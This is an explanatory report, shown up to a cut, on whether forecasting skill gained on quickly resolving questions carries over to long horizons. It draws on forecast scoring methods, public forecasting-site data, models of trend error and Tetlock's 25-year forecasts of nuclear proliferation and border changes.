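# Does forecasting skill trained on fast-resolving questions transfer to long horizons?

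## What does it mean for forecasting skill to carry over to distant questions?

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events that no formula settles in advance, such as elections, wars, prices and inventions. People and AI language models can get better at it, provided someone scores their forecasts. Nearly all the forecasts scored so far concern questions that resolve within days or months. Many decisions about nuclear weapons, pensions or new technology depend on forecasts of outcomes ten or more years away, and it is not obvious that skill gained on near questions helps at all with distant ones.

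*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of AI forecasting that draws many of its questions from regularly updated datasets. In one template, the forecaster gives the probability that a figure, such as the monthly number of protests in Niger, will be at least 10% above its present level by a certain date. *ForecastBench* collects eight forecasts for each question of this type, with the same subject, data source and threshold but different dates. One date is 30 days away, and the furthest is 3,650 days away.

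A forecaster who gives 70% on the 30-day question finds out within about a month whether protests rose. They learn little from one answer, since a 70% event fails to happen three times in ten. But they can repeat the exercise every month and for many countries, and may notice that the events they put at 70% happen only half the time. They could complete about 120 monthly rounds before the ten-year question resolves. A forecaster answering the ten-year question gets only one result, and by then a person has probably moved on, or an AI model has long been out of service.

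Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call rapid feedback on accuracy "a prerequisite for learning". They say this creates a bind, because the most important questions may take decades to answer and the relevance of fast-resolving questions is debatable. Researchers face the same delay. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that the ideal experiment on long-range forecasts would take at least ten years to produce its first results.

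Resolution is when a question's answer becomes known and someone can score the forecast. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. Short-range forecasts have horizons of under one year, mid-range forecasts one to ten years, and long-range forecasts ten years or more, which is also Muehlhauser's threshold. Older work uses these terms more loosely. In his 2005 study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock counted three to five years as "long-term". Transfer means improvement on long-range questions that comes from practice or training on short-range ones.

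This report often refers to two groups of forecasters, superforecasters and language models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the name began with the 60 best participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and colleagues launched in 2011. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, as Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) set it up in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a language model outputs a probability for an event and receives a reward that depends on how close the probability was to what happened.

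### How to score a forecast

The reward in that training method is the negative Brier score. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

If an event's true probability is p, the average score for a forecast of f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Forecasters like this score because the first term is zero only when f equals p, so they do best by reporting what they believe. The score misleads because the second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and that differs greatly from one set of questions to another.

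The base rate of an event is how often events of its kind have happened in the past. A forecaster who knows only the correct base rate b will get an average Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A score of 0.06 is therefore bad on the rarer events, because forecasting the base rate would do better, while 0.20 is respectable on the events that happen half the time.

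In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show how far this can distort a ranking. They imagine a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 coin tosses, graded by Brier score, where lower is better. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but only gives the base rate on the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but improves on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.1. The second forecaster gets the clearly better score, although predicting every rare event is far more remarkable.

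A raw score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple method on the same questions. Muehlhauser gives the example of forecasting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years, which would be correct but show little skill. He suggests comparing forecasters with a poll of educated people or a straight-line extrapolation of the past trend. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use two baselines besides the 50% guess. One is to predict that nothing changes. The other is to forecast the base rate for each period, which is hard to beat because they computed those rates afterwards from what happened, so no forecaster could have known them. A natural measure of skill is the share of the baseline's error that a forecaster removes. For example, a forecaster who scores 0.20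 against a baseline of 0.25 removes a fifth of the error.

Rescaling the Brier score does not solve these problems. The ForecastBench team now reports a "Brier Index", which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage, so that always guessing 50% earns 50%. The index is easier to read, but ForecastBench handles differences in question difficulty with a separate adjustment, which it applies to the Brier scores first.

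Two different abilities go into a good score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 30%, about 30% occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out a standard way to split the average Brier score along these lines:

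Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty here is the score a forecaster would get by always reporting the overall base rate. This "base rate judge" has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

Paleka and colleagues use a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, to show that a forecaster can be worse calibrated but more useful. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated because one in five of the front-runners wins, while 10% forecasts imply one in ten. It still has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

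The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the conclave example, the forecaster who gave everyone 1% has an AUC of 0.5, and the informed forecaster has an AUC of 0.98.

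AUC is useful for comparing horizons because it depends much less on the base rate. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, compared 18 measures of predictive accuracy using data on whether people arrested in a Florida county reoffended. Across 156 versions of the data with different shares of reoffenders, AUC varied least. However, AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster who halves every probability keeps the same AUC, even though the new probabilities may be badly wrong.

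### How risk adds up over time

Many long-range questions have the form "will this happen by a certain year?", and for these the horizon changes the answer in a way that has nothing to do with insight. The useful quantity is the hazard rate: the probability that an event happens in one period, given that it has not happened yet. To get through ten years without the event, the world has to get through each year in turn. The probability of that, as *Survival prediction models*, an introduction to the statistics of waiting times, puts it for the general case, is the product of the yearly probabilities of escape. If the hazard rate is the same number f every year, the probability of at least one occurrence in T years is

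P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues use nuclear war as their example. If the risk is 1% each year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. They describe two tempting mistakes, adding the yearly risks to get 100% and averaging them to get 1%. By the same arithmetic, a house with a 1% yearly flood risk has a 26% chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage, as FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* warns.

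The 63.4% century risk assumes that the years are independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the century risk is now about 43%, half of the 86.7% that a 2% yearly risk would give. The years are no longer independent for this forecaster, because every quiet decade is evidence that the true risk is zero. The formula also fails if the hazard rate changes over time, as it would if relations between nuclear powers got steadily worse.

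Compounding also makes the base-rate problem worse for anyone comparing scores across horizons. Suppose an event has a steady hazard rate of 2% a year and a forecaster knows only this. On one-year questions, the forecaster's average Brier score is about 0.02. On 25-year questions, the probability of the event rises to about 40% and the average score to 0.24, twelve times as high, even though the forecaster knows just as much. At still longer horizons, the score improves again because the event becomes close to certain. A rise in raw Brier scores with distance therefore cannot by itself show that forecasting skill declines.

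### Three separate questions

"Does forecasting skill carry over?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Is the distant outcome predictable at all? To find out, compare long-range forecasts with a simple baseline.
2. Do the forecasters who lead at short range also lead at long range? This takes scores for the same forecasters at both horizons.
3. Does training on short-range questions cause better long-range forecasts? Here the comparison is between forecasters who had the training and otherwise similar ones who did not.

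Only the third question is about transfer. A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. A statistics office asks 100 analysts how likely each of 200 towns is to have fewer people than today in one month, and then in ten years. Half the towns shrink over each period, so forecasting the base rate of 50% for every town gives a Brier score of 0.25 both times. The analysts average 0.20 at one month and 0.23 at ten years, so the ten-year outcome is somewhat predictable. The ten analysts who do best at one month also beat the average at ten years, with 0.19, because they know each town's age structure, which helps over both periods.

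Before collecting the ten-year forecasts, however, the office had picked 50 of the analysts at random and given them a year of monthly questions with prompt scores. Their one-month average improved from 0.20 to 0.16, but their ten-year average was 0.23, the same as for the 50 who had no practice. They had learned which towns report late to the population register and which revise their figures in spring. So the ten-year outcome is predictable, and the analysts who forecast best at one month also forecast best at ten years, but the skill gained from practice does not transfer.

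The second answer is enough for an office that only wants to choose whom to ask about 2036, but an office deciding whether to pay for the course needs the third. The two answers are easy to confuse because good short-range scores go together with something desirable in both cases. Muehlhauser lists this problem among the main obstacles to learning from past long-range forecasts: very few studies allow a confident conclusion about what made some forecasts more accurate than others.

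Practice might improve long-range scores even when nobody can foresee the outcomes. If the ten-year outcomes were coin tosses, nobody could reliably beat 0.25, and an analyst who habitually says 90% would average 0.41. If the analyst learns from a year of monthly scores to say 50% instead, the long-range score falls to 0.25, and the improvement has transferred. The ranking of analysts might also reverse at the longer horizon. Those who score best at one month by projecting last month's change forward could score worst at ten years if shrinking towns tend to recover.

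## How fast does accuracy fall as forecasts reach further ahead?

Scored human forecasts are plentiful up to about a year ahead, scarce at five years and very rare at ten. Tetlock's 2005 study, *Expert Political Judgment*, is the best source for the middle of that range. Tetlock asked most questions over two periods, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next two years, and over the next five. By 2005 only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, so the published results compare forecasts one or two years ahead with those mostly three to five years ahead.

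The footnotes to Muehlhauser's review on the website of Open Philanthropy give the scores, along with Tetlock's guide to reading them. Converted with that guide, they look like this:

| Forecasters | Horizon | Average gap between probabilities and frequencies | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts | mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
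| Non-experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts | mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

The left column measures calibration and the right column measures discrimination. Experts' discrimination fell by about a fifth from the shorter horizon to the longer one. Non-experts' discrimination fell less, and their calibration improved slightly.

Tetlock later wrote that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser found a smaller drop than that sentence suggests. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper on whether anyone can predictably influence the far future, also says Tetlock's reading may be too pessimistic, since the experts' forecasts stayed significantly above chance. Both points seem right, but the experts did not forecast well one or two years out either.

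Two data points are too few to determine how far discrimination would fall by ten years. Assuming the two groups of forecasts average 1.5 and 4 years ahead, experts would keep about a quarter of their short-term discrimination at ten years if it falls by the same amount each year, or about two-fifths if it falls by the same proportion.

The Good Judgment Project provides more detail on the first year. Most of its questions had horizons of one to six months. An unpublished report to the project's government sponsor plotted AUC against the time left before each question closed, and Open Philanthropy reproduced the chart in footnote 17 of the review. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups were almost always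 right.

Superforecasters' accuracy seems to fall steeply over the first few months and then level off, at least up to a year. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is compatible with a fairly slow decline beyond that, but stresses that nobody can know from these data. Another reason for caution is that forecasts made 375 days out come only from questions that stayed open that long, which may differ from the month-long questions that supply many of the forecasts near closing.

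### Why public forecasting sites show almost no decline

The same difficulty is much worse on public forecasting sites. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, two sites used mainly by hobbyists. The Metaculus forecasts are medians across users, while the PredictionBook forecasts come from individuals. The longest horizon was nearly four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook, but half the forecasts on each site reached about four months ahead or less, and three-quarters reached less than a year.

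niplav measured the relation between horizon and Brier score in three ways: across all forecasts, across questions (using each question's average score and the time from its opening to its resolution), and within each question. A positive number in the table means that the score gets worse with distance.

| Comparison | Metaculus, change in Brier score per 30 days | PredictionBook, change in Brier score per 30 days |
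|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | +0.0004 | −0.0003 |
| One question against another | −0.0002 | −0.0006 |
| Forecasts on the same question | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Across all the forecasts niplav analyzed, accuracy hardly changed with how far ahead they reached, and on PredictionBook the more distant forecasts were slightly more accurate. In a comparison between questions, covering 557 on Metaculus and 13,356 on PredictionBook, the relationship between distance and accuracy was indistinguishable from zero on Metaculus and statistically significant but tiny on PredictionBook. Accuracy clearly fell with distance only when niplav compared forecasts on the same question.

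The likely explanation is that people ask different kinds of questions about the far future. As niplav points out, long-running questions often concern population, climate or other well-modelled trends, while short ones tend to concern markets and elections. Suppose a site has election questions that open a month ahead, and forecasts on them get an average Brier score of 0.20. Its population questions open three years ahead, and forecasts on them score 0.10 at the start and 0.02 in the last month. If half the month-ahead forecasts are about elections and half about population, they average 0.11, while the three-year forecasts average 0.10. Accuracy then seems to improve slightly with distance, even though the error on the population questions is five times higher at three years than at one month.

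Comparing forecasts on the same question removes the difference in subject, but other problems remain. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a fixed date, and these usually get easier as the date approaches because less time remains for it to happen. This is true even if the forecaster learns nothing about the causes. Suppose a dictator has a steady risk of losing power that adds up to 30% over a year. In January, a forecaster who knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on the question "Will the dictator fall by 31 December?" If the dictator is still in power on 1 December, the remaining risk is about 3% and the expected score is 0.03.

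Early resolution has the opposite effect, making short-range forecasts look less accurate. If the dictator falls on 2 December, the question resolves at once, and the 3% forecast from the day before counts as a very bad one-day forecast. Like most analysts of these sites, niplav measures the horizon back from the actual resolution, so the forecaster could not have known that it was one day. On PredictionBook, different people may also have made the early and late forecasts on a question.

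The size of the decline within questions is not reliable either. On the Metaculus data, niplav's average straight line passes 1, the worst possible Brier score, at a horizon of less than a year. niplav also fitted curves that level off at 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, to estimate when forecasts become nearly random. One type of curve gave 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook, while another gave about 75 days for Metaculus and less than one day for PredictionBook. The estimates depend almost entirely on the choice of curve, and niplav warns readers not to put too much trust in them.

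### What old long-range forecasts can teach

Muehlhauser tried scoring old long-range forecasts instead of waiting for new ones to resolve, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. He gives five reasons besides the missing baselines and the difficulty of isolating causes.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others are clear enough, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a record of 50% correct could mean good calibration or extreme overconfidence. They also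 had little reason to try hard, since usually nobody planned to check their forecasts. It is also unclear how far any results would apply to grantmakers today, who use different questions and methods.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is a good test of these complaints because it was one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that the two thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded each forecast from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and Albright averaged their grades (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45 of the 100 counted as accurate. The forecast of direct satellite broadcasts to homes scored well, while the one for human hibernation scored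 badly.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser tentatively takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive. A separate list of "less likely" innovations supports this reading, because the odds offered there go as high as five to one, or 83%. If Kahn and Wiener had put 92.5% on every item on the main list, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as saying 50% each time. If they meant something closer to 65%, it would have been about 0.29, still worse than saying 50%.

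Most of Muehlhauser's complaints apply to this list. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so there is no baseline. The panel disagreed widely about how many had arrived, particularly for vague entries such as new techniques for keeping fit. The list is decent evidence of overconfidence, but it can't be used to measure how accuracy changes with distance, because all 100 items share the same deadline. Even at that single horizon, accuracy varied greatly by subject. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, far above the overall rate.

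In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter horizons and when they used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

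These results are plausible, but forecasters choose their methods and questions, and quantitative methods need subjects with good data. Fye and colleagues also reported that long-term forecasts "have a worse success rate than a random guess". This finding depends on how they modeled a random guess, and Muehlhauser does not find their model convincing.

Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which aimed to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser explains in notes on Open Philanthropy's site that its scoring had a serious flaw. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description already fitted in 1972, so Mullins scored the forecast as wrong by 13 years. A 1978 forecast put the share of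 Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but Mullins scored the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though other researchers could rescore the forecasts it collected.

### A simple model of how errors grow

Because there is so little direct evidence, it helps to know how much accuracy should decline when nothing unusual happens. Suppose a quantity follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus an independent random shock with standard deviation s. A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then projects it t years forward from today's value.

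The forecast will miss partly because of shocks that have not happened yet. Each adds s² to the variance of the error, so t years add ts². The forecaster will also have the drift slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of s²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after t years the miss is t times as large and its variance t² times as large. That adds t²s²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances simply add up:

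error variance = s²(t + t²/m)

With 20 years of history, the variance is 1.05s² at one year, 15s² at ten and 40s² at twenty. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows about sixfold between one year and twenty. Future shocks account for most of the variance until the horizon is as long as the history, and error in the estimated drift accounts for most of it after that. A longer history reduces only the drift error, so even with unlimited history the variance at twenty years would be 20s².

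A yes-or-no question about a quantity can get easier at longer horizons even as the quantity's actual value becomes much harder to forecast. Suppose the estimated drift is half the size of a typical shock, again with 20 years of history. The probability that the quantity will be higher than today is then about 69% after one year and 94% after twenty, because the drift accumulates steadily while the shocks partly cancel out. This may be one reason some distant questions on public sites are easy.

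Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the model on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used the logarithm of cost, so a constant drift means a constant percentage fall each year. From each possible past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, estimating the drift from only the previous five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

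The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as t + t²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as the basic formula implies. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by letting shocks carry over from one year to the next, so that an unusually large fall in cost tends to be followed by another. When they chose the amount of carry-over to fit the errors, the model matched them at nearly every horizon, but that amount was well above the average they estimated from the individual technologies. Using up to 16 years of history instead of five reduced the errors about as much as the model predicts, which suggests that most trends were fairly stable.

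These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the sample makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. Few of the series were long enough to test forecasts close to 20 years ahead, and at the longer horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

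Knowing more about the causes of a trend may not make forecasts of it more accurate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used 51 products and technologies to test forecasts based on the idea that costs fall by a fixed proportion each time cumulative production doubles. These forecasts were about as accurate as extending the past trend in cost, even though they assumed that future production was known. This was because production of most of the technologies grew at a steady rate, so knowing it added little to knowing the date.

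Forecasts can also have large errors and still be well calibrated. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2021) tested statistical forecasts up to 50 years ahead on historical data from several countries. For growth in income per person, inflation and growth in labour productivity, several of their models gave ranges that were meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time and did so about that often in the median country. So a forecaster may be able to state accurately how uncertain the next few decades are, even when the range is too wide to settle a decision.

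### Chaotic systems and things that barely change

Errors can grow much faster in a chaotic system than in a random walk, because a tiny mistake about the present multiplies by a roughly constant factor at each step. If the error doubles every day, it is about 1,000 times larger after ten days, and measuring today's conditions twice as precisely extends useful forecasts by only one day. The error stops growing when it is as large as the system's normal variation, and from then on no forecast beats the base rate. Tetlock blames this "butterfly effect" for the limits on political forecasting. The modest decline in accuracy between one and five years in *Expert Political Judgment* neither confirms nor refutes this, because the experts could already have lost most of their accuracy within the first year.

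Error does not always keep growing as forecasts reach further ahead. niplav gives the example of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its position one second after release is hard to predict, but its position an hour later is easy to predict, because friction will have brought it to rest.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects, national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, for forecasts reaching as far as 25 years ahead. Borders hardly move over most decades, so, as with other rare events, a forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by always giving the base rate. But a government worried about a particular border would learn little from that forecast.

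## Has anyone forecast 25 years ahead with success?

Forecasters have had limited success 25 years ahead. The best evidence comes from a side project of *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked students of world politics for probabilistic forecasts, 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, of which countries would become nuclear powers. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored them. They admit that they never made the exercise a priority, because few people expected any skill at 25 years.

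Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 participants counted as specialists because they agreed that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In 1997, participants rated their own expertise on a five-point scale, and could choose one of the top two ratings only if they had written articles or other analyses on the subject. By that rule, 11 of the 34 were specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists.

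Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were harder than whether Pakistan was likelier than Iceland to get the bomb, but not as hopeless as naming the American president 25 years ahead. They therefore used outcomes that changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Each year's nuclear list had 21 candidates, including states with weapons programmes, such as North Korea, and states that had given one up, such as South Africa. To count as a "yes", a state had to officially declare itself a nuclear power and have carried out at least one verifiable test explosion. India had exploded a device in 1974 without making such a declaration, so the 1988 forecasters had to judge whether it would make one. The other list had 40 possible secessions and boundary changes.

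### The scores

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score for always forecasting the true frequency of change over that period.

| Subject | Horizon | Changes | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
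| Borders | 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists and generalists both beat the base rate at 25 years on nuclear weapons and on borders. The specialists did clearly better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentaries on the study, also gives AUC figures. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75, with no clear difference between the groups. Forecasting nuclear weapons 25 years ahead was therefore easier than forecasting borders five years ahead.

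The specialists' accuracy appears to decline less over longer horizons when measured by AUC than by Brier score. Their Brier scores were about two-thirds lower than the base rate's at ten years but only half lower at 25. On questions about borders, both groups' scores were about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, and little more than a tenth lower at 25.

Proliferation specialists exaggerated the danger less than generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they studied. When the specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

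### Five hard countries

Most of the specialists' advantage came from a few states. These are the average 25-year forecasts from both years combined, except for India, which only the 1988 group forecast.

| Country | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
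| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |

The generalists knew these five were the countries to worry about, but could hardly tell them apart. If each group's average counts as a single forecast, the generalists' Brier score on the five is 0.23, barely better than saying 50% every time. The specialists' score is 0.13, although they did worse than the generalists on Iran.

The generalists' averages still ranked the three future nuclear powers in the top three, with Pakistan two points above Iraq. Their AUC was only 0.89 because it pools individual forecasts, which varied a lot, and averaging cancels out much of that variation. Tetlock and colleagues found that combining forecasts helped most at 25 years. A method designed to merge different people's knowledge did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average did slightly better at 25, perhaps because most of the disagreement by then was noise.

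### How forecasters added up risk

Forecasters were told that a cumulative risk can never fall as the period gets longer, but they decided how fast it should rise. Tetlock and colleagues used each five-year forecast to calculate what the later ones would be if the risk stayed constant and compounded. Suppose someone answers 20%, 50% and 80% for 5, 10 and 25 years. A constant risk of 20% every five years compounds to 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25, so the person's later answers are on average 13.5 points higher than a constant risk implies. Adding the risks instead gives 40% and 100%, which differ from the person's answers by 15 points on average.

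Across all the forecasts, the compounding formula differed from people's later forecasts by 8 percentage points on average, and simple adding differed by 10. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than the compounding formula implies, and the proliferation specialists came closest to matching it.

Forecasts of nuclear war show a similar pattern. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. A constant annual risk that gives 5% over 10 years would give 12% over 25, 23% over 50 and 40% over 100. The generalists' forecast was 13% within 10 years, which would compound to 75% over a century, but their average forecast for the century was 42%. Part of that gap may come from averaging people who disagreed widely, because their average would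 grow more slowly than a constant risk even if each person assumed one.

The evidence that coherent forecasters are also more accurate is weak, though Tetlock and colleagues take all this as a sign that they are. Specialists were more accurate on nuclear weapons, but their advantage in coherence was not statistically significant when the team tested it across both subjects.

A forecast below the formula's result isn't always a mistake, because the formula doesn't hold for a forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk. The answer scale also distorted the comparison, because rounding could make coherent forecasts look incoherent. The scale moved in steps of ten points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who saw a 4% risk over five years had to round it to zero, but could sensibly answer 20% for 25 years, because 4% every five years compounds to 18%.

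### Why nuclear weapons were easier than borders

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested in one of the commentaries that the answer is "causal regularity", or how consistently the same causes lead to the same outcome. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise his argument, expertise helps most when regularity is moderate, because generalists also forecast correctly when causes are very regular and nobody does when they are very irregular. A state needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can list them. Borders change in so many different ways that knowing about Quebec does little to help someone forecast what will happen in Kosovo.

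Tetlock and colleagues quote a forecaster who used this sort of knowledge in 1997. The forecaster wrote that many states could build the bomb but powerful forces deterred them, and that sanctions were too weak to hold back nationalism in South Asia and North Korea. The forecaster expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon, and put North Korea 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

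Treisman's research suggests that causal regularity can make the distant future easier to forecast than the near future. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) found that economic development is associated with more democratic government, but mostly over 10 to 20 years. Higher income tends to bring democracy only after a dictator leaves office, and in the short run faster growth helps the dictator stay. Someone who understood this might forecast democratization badly over the next two years but reasonably well over the next twenty. However, the pattern comes from past data, and the research didn't test any forecasts made in advance.

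Causal regularity is a plausible explanation, but it was proposed after the scores were known. Tetlock and colleagues treat the high AUC on nuclear weapons as a sign of regular causes, which makes the argument partly circular. In a fair test, researchers would rate how regular the causes are for a new set of subjects, then check whether specialists do best where the ratings predict they will.

Paul Poast, another political scientist, gives a more practical reason. Building a nuclear weapon is a technical problem, and people who follow it in the news tend to underestimate how hard it is. Poast points out in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that border disputes take less technical knowledge to understand, so generalists are at less of a disadvantage.

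Etel Solingen, the third commentator, blames neorealism, a theory that was popular when the forecasts were made. According to this theory, states have no world government to protect them, so they must defend themselves or rely on stronger allies. Because allies may prove unreliable, more and more states should want their own nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2023. Tetlock and colleagues report Solingen's conjecture that generalists reasoned this way, while specialists also considered domestic politics and sanctions.

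To check this, Tetlock and colleagues picked eight states that neorealists would have considered likely to seek the bomb but that never declared one, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists for six of the eight, and averaged about 19% across all eight, against about 15% for specialists. However, generalists also gave higher probabilities for the 12 other candidates that stayed non-nuclear, at 8% against 4%, and were about 20 points lower on the three that went nuclear. Their forecasts were less extreme in both directions, as one would expect of people who knew less, whether or not they believed in neorealism.

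Poast also objects, more basically, that yes-or-no questions may be the wrong way to judge experts, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale violence, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. That is too generous, because the forecast was never tested if its condition was never met.

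The objection does matter when a forecast's condition is met. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. The first gives North Korea's regime a 20% chance of surviving ten years, and a 90% chance of having the bomb by then if it survives. The second gives the regime a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of having the bomb if it does. Both therefore forecast an 18% chance of a nuclear North Korea by 2007, and both get a very poor Brier score of 0.67, even though the first understood the weapons programme and the second understood the regime. Separate questions about survival and the bomb would have shown this difference.

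### How much weight the result can bear

The study's biggest weakness is that very few new nuclear powers appeared. The five "yes" outcomes at 25 years come from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. Pakistan tested in 1998 in response to India's tests that year, so even the three countries' outcomes were not independent.

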